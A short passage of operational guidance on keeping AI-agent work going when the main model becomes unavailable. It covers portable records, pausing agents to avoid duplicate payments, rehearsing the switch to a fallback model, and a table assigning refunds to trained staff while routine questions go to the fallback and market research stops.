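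A fallback model can continue an agent's unfinished work only if it has the agent's records. The organization should keep its own copy of each agent's instructions, history and completed actions in a format that another model can read, because records stored only with the provider may become unavailable along with the main model. When that model is shut down, operators should pause the agents and check any actions still in progress before starting the fallback. Otherwise, the fallback may send the same payment twice. Operators can rehearse the switch by blocking one agent's access to the main model at a quiet hour.

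Someone also has to decide, before any emergency, which work people will take over and which will simply stop:

| Work | When the model disappears |
|---|---|
| Routine customer questions | Switch to the tested fallback |
| Refunds, 60 a day | People take over |
| Weekly market research | Stop until the model returns |

The refunds take 10 minutes each, or 10 hours a day in total, so the company needs two trained people with access to the payment system. Without them, 1,080 customers would be waiting after 18 days. The market research can wait. When the model is available again, staff should delete the missed weekly jobs so that the agent doesn't run them all at once.
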